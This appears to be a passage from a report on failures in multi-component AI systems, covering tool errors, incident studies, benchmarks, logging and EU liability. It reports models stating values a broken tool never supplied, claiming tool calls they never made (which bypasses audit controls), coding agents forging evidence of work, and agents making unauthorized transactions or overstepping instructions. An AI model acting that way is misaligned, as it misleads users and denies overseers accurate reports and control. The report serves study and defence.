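Suppose a check catches 90% of the errors at each step, never rejects correct work, and triggers one retry. If the retry succeeds 98% of the time, all six steps succeed for 98.6% of requests, compared with 88.6% without the check. But a model that misreads a timetable once may well misread it again. If only half of the retries succeed, all six steps succeed for 93.6% of requests. Retrying therefore works best when something changes between attempts, such as the source or the model.

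A check also has to be better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Gurram tested a monitor that used fixed rules to withhold suspicious answers. It ran in about seven millionths of a second and reduced the number of wrong answers, but withholding the same number of answers at random reduced it just as much.

### Failures labelled as success

A tool that fails can report an error, or it can return useless data labelled "ok". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases with questions about invented records, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, and every reply from the tool was unusable. The model's response counted as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for not answering. The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 688 questions.

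| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout, labelled as an error | 0.0% |
| "Ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "Ok", but no data | 8.1% |
| "Ok", but in a format without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "Ok", but out of date or expired | 18.6% |
| "Ok", but garbled | 23.3% |
| "Ok", but with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model's answers were honest whenever the software labelled the failure, so the people who build the tools can fix part of the problem. For example, last winter's ferry timetable could include an expiry date, which the software would check before the model reads anything.

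The overall rate of 14.1% is much higher than users would see, because most real tool calls return usable data. Sethi and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked. An application could require the same statement and hide it from the user.

Empty results can mislead even when the tool works properly. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a user asking a factory assistant about faults at the bonding station. The assistant's model looked up BOND-1, a station that did not exist. The database returned no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later test, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it used in 72 tool calls. If the tool had rejected unknown names with an error, the model would probably have reported the problem.

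A model's performance can change a lot when its provider updates it without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Developers had no published list of changes and could not go back to the earlier version.

### Tools that the model never called

Models sometimes report results from a tool they did not use. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) call this "tool bypass" in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. They point out that it also gets around security and audit controls, which have no tool call to inspect.

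In Gurram's experiments, the share of runs with such a false report ranged from zero to 42.5%, depending on the model. The surrounding software caused much of this. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. A developer could prevent that by rejecting any answer that comes with a tool call that hasn't run yet.

Users of coding tools encounter similar behaviour. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these, the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and 53 involved forged evidence, such as a false history of code changes. Users report only what they notice, so these counts don't show how often agents do this.

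OpenAI tests a simple version of the problem by giving a model a task that needs a web search, making the search tool unavailable, and checking whether the model admits this in its final message. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. GPT-6 Sol's rate works out at about 5%. GPT-6 Luna, the small model that free users get, improved less. Its predecessor's rate was nearly three times as high.

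OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning effort and without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the rates in ChatGPT could be quite different.

### The study of 150 incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, October 2026) is the broadest collection of failures between components. It sorts 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components into 23 failure modes in five categories.

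| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | A search index is out of date or no longer matches the search model |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | The model invents content when the retrieved text is poor |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | The system retries without end |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data changes type between components |

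One company's search system turned documents and queries into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer model, but the system still used the old model for queries. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and the assistant wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

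About half of the incidents (51%) were silent in this way. They took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and introduced one fault for each failure mode. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy.

- A circuit breaker stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds. It reduced the average number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.
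- Quality gates check, for example, whether retrieved text is relevant before the model reads it. They caught 73% of silent failures.
- Separate resource limits for each component reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%.
- Checks on what an output meant caught 81% of errors that had passed the format checks.
- Strict data formats prevented 92% of integration failures.

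With three or more remedies, the system recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes instead of 28.7.

These percentages come from a narrow sample of 150 incidents. Of these, 97 came from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects, mostly around two popular toolkits, and the other 53 came from a few unnamed organizations. The study did not count the requests that these systems handled successfully, so its percentages describe the collected incidents and not the chance of failure. It also included only incidents with a documented cause, which excludes silent failures that nobody discovered. The true share of silent failures could therefore be higher than 51%, and the average delay longer than 4.2 days.

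The researchers tested the remedies only against faults they chose, in one system with small, older models. The comparison system had basic monitoring but lacked even ordinary retries, a weakness that Paul and Nandy acknowledge. Recovery times were in minutes, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the remedies would handle failures that take days to notice.

In one of their examples, the number 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 on its way between two programs and then failed a test for equality. This can't have happened as described, because standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both as the same number. It may be a slip in the retelling, but outsiders can't check the anonymous reports for other mistakes.

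*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the finding about silent failures. It examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of that gap may exist because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

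However, only 14.5% of the severe incidents at Microsoft involved invalid output from a model. Degraded performance made up 49.8% and failed deployments 35.7%. Microsoft was running models for other companies to build on, and this part of the study left out minor incidents, so these percentages cannot be compared with Paul and Nandy's. Both studies report that ordinary monitors miss many AI failures, but neither shows how often ChatGPT or Gemini fails silently.

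### Testing a model and testing a product

OpenAI ran many of the tests in the Astra card without the safeguards included in the product. Such tests are a sensible way to find out how the model behaves if a filter fails, but they don't measure the product's failure rate.

One test in the card measures both. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and counted the outcomes the user didn't want. It ran the test with and without the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval.

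| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths but barely changed Astra's overall rate, so no standard correction can convert a model's test result into a result for the product that uses it. OpenAI also deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so even the rates with the policy are higher than they would be in normal use.

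A new product can reveal problems in a model that its developer has already tested. On 29 September, 26 days after the card came out, OpenAI added results for dots, always-on agents that use the same Astra model. In a series of seven tasks, a dot moderately overstepped its instructions in 8.6% of samples, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With twelve tasks, the figure was 19.7%, compared with the roughly 14% expected if every task carried the same independent risk. The excess could be due to chance, but tests of single requests would have missed the problem either way.

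Cards can also contain errors. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. The product can change without an update to the card, for example when a company rewrites a standing instruction or a tool description.

One OpenAI method comes closer to a product test. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the new model regenerate the last turn, using the real product's software and instructions, while a language model imitated the tools. When a judge model tried to pick out the real run, it chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. A similar test of ChatGPT would also need to cover memory, safety switches and the media generators.

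### What tool-use benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks of tool use each cover a different part of an assistant's work. The table includes some results from earlier sections.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling items used by Patel and colleagues | Whether the model writes the right call | GPT-5.6 Sol: 82.8% with code, 72.2% with JSON |
| τ²-bench | Whether a simulated customer's order or booking ends in the right state | GPT-5: 77.7%; Orchestrator-8B: 80.2% |
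| BrowseComp | Whether the model finds one obscure fact on the web | Claude Opus 4.6, with filtering: 61.6% |
| OpenAI's workplace test | Whether the model does something the user didn't want | GPT-6 Astra, with policy: 3.0% did |
| OpenAI's broken-search test | Whether the model admits that it couldn't search | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% did not |

The τ²-bench scores are from 2025, and newer models probably score higher. None of these tests covers an automatic router, a usage limit, an image generator or a spoken conversation. A model could do well on all five and still list Wednesday's cancelled ferry on the poster, because no test compares the finished image with the ferry company's page.

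The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of model. Gurram rescored a set of tests whose reference answers often only described the task, with phrases such as "Event deleted". On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a crude text comparison and 5.6% under a program that checked the tool calls, the resulting state and the values in the answer. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the program could check, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the question.

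Language models acting as judges also did poorly. After the tampering, they detected an increase in wrong answers of only 2.5 points, while the program detected one of 22 points. These flaws were found in one set of tests, but they are a good reason to prefer benchmarks that check what happened, as τ²-bench does.

### A record of one answer

To find out why the ferry poster was wrong, an investigator would need a record of what each component received and returned. It would have to include at least the following.

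| Entry | Details to keep | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name and exact version of each, and any routing or fallback decision | The provider changed the model overnight |
| Instructions and tool list | Version in use at the time | A new description led the model to the wrong tool |
| Tool calls | Arguments, raw results, errors and times | The model searched for the wrong week, or never searched |
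| Sources | Address, time of retrieval and the text that the model read | The ferry company corrected its page later |
| Classifier decisions | Classifier, version and result | A false alarm moved the request to a weaker model |
| Generated prompts | The exact instruction and reference pictures | The word "daily" hid the cancellation |
| Output | Text and files as the user saw them | The image generator misdrew a digit |

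The surrounding software has to write this record, because a model's account of its tool use may be false. Cesarano and Monperrus describe systems that already log requests, outputs, retrieved text and tool calls. But monitoring focuses on delays and error rates, which do not explain why an assistant's behaviour has changed. A full record would show where the cancellation disappeared, although an investigator still could not reproduce the answer exactly, since a model's output varies.

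Privacy is the main objection to keeping this record. If the assistant searched the user's mail, the record contains messages from people who never agreed to have them stored, and a thief or a court could obtain them. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a model's training.

Storage cost is less of an obstacle. A request in which the model reads 50,000 tokens produces about 200 KB of text. A hypothetical billion such requests a day would produce 200 terabytes before compression, which a large technology company can afford to store. Pictures and sound would take more space.

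A reasonable compromise is to keep versions, times and decisions for every answer but delete the contents within days unless the user reports a problem. The records that are kept would reveal little about the user. For a public web page, the company could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of a few dozen bytes, so that an investigator with a saved copy of the page could confirm that it matches the text the model received. Users should be able to see their own records, perhaps without the classifier details that would help someone evade the safeguards.

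### Who is responsible when several firms supply parts

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, from an AI system, which is the finished product. If a travel company builds an assistant on OpenAI's language model, sends poster requests to Google's image generator and gets sailing times from a ferry company, OpenAI is the provider of the language model and the travel company is the provider of the system. A hotel that uses the assistant at its front desk is a deployer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI provides both the model and the system.

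The duties begin at different times.

- Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, including technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
- Rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law of July 2026 postponed both dates.

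The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. An assistant that makes ferry posters isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anything like the full record above.

The Act's strictest duties for models depend largely on training, because it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari objects that tools and memory can make a deployed system more capable without further training. He also cites a legal critique that the Act leaves largely unresolved who is responsible when deployed systems cause harm.

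The Act doesn't set out who compensates an injured person, either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant can sue the maker of the product and, if a defective component caused the harm, usually the maker of that component. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a passenger whose only loss was a missed boat would have to rely on a contract or other national law. If a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives suppliers a reason to keep good records.
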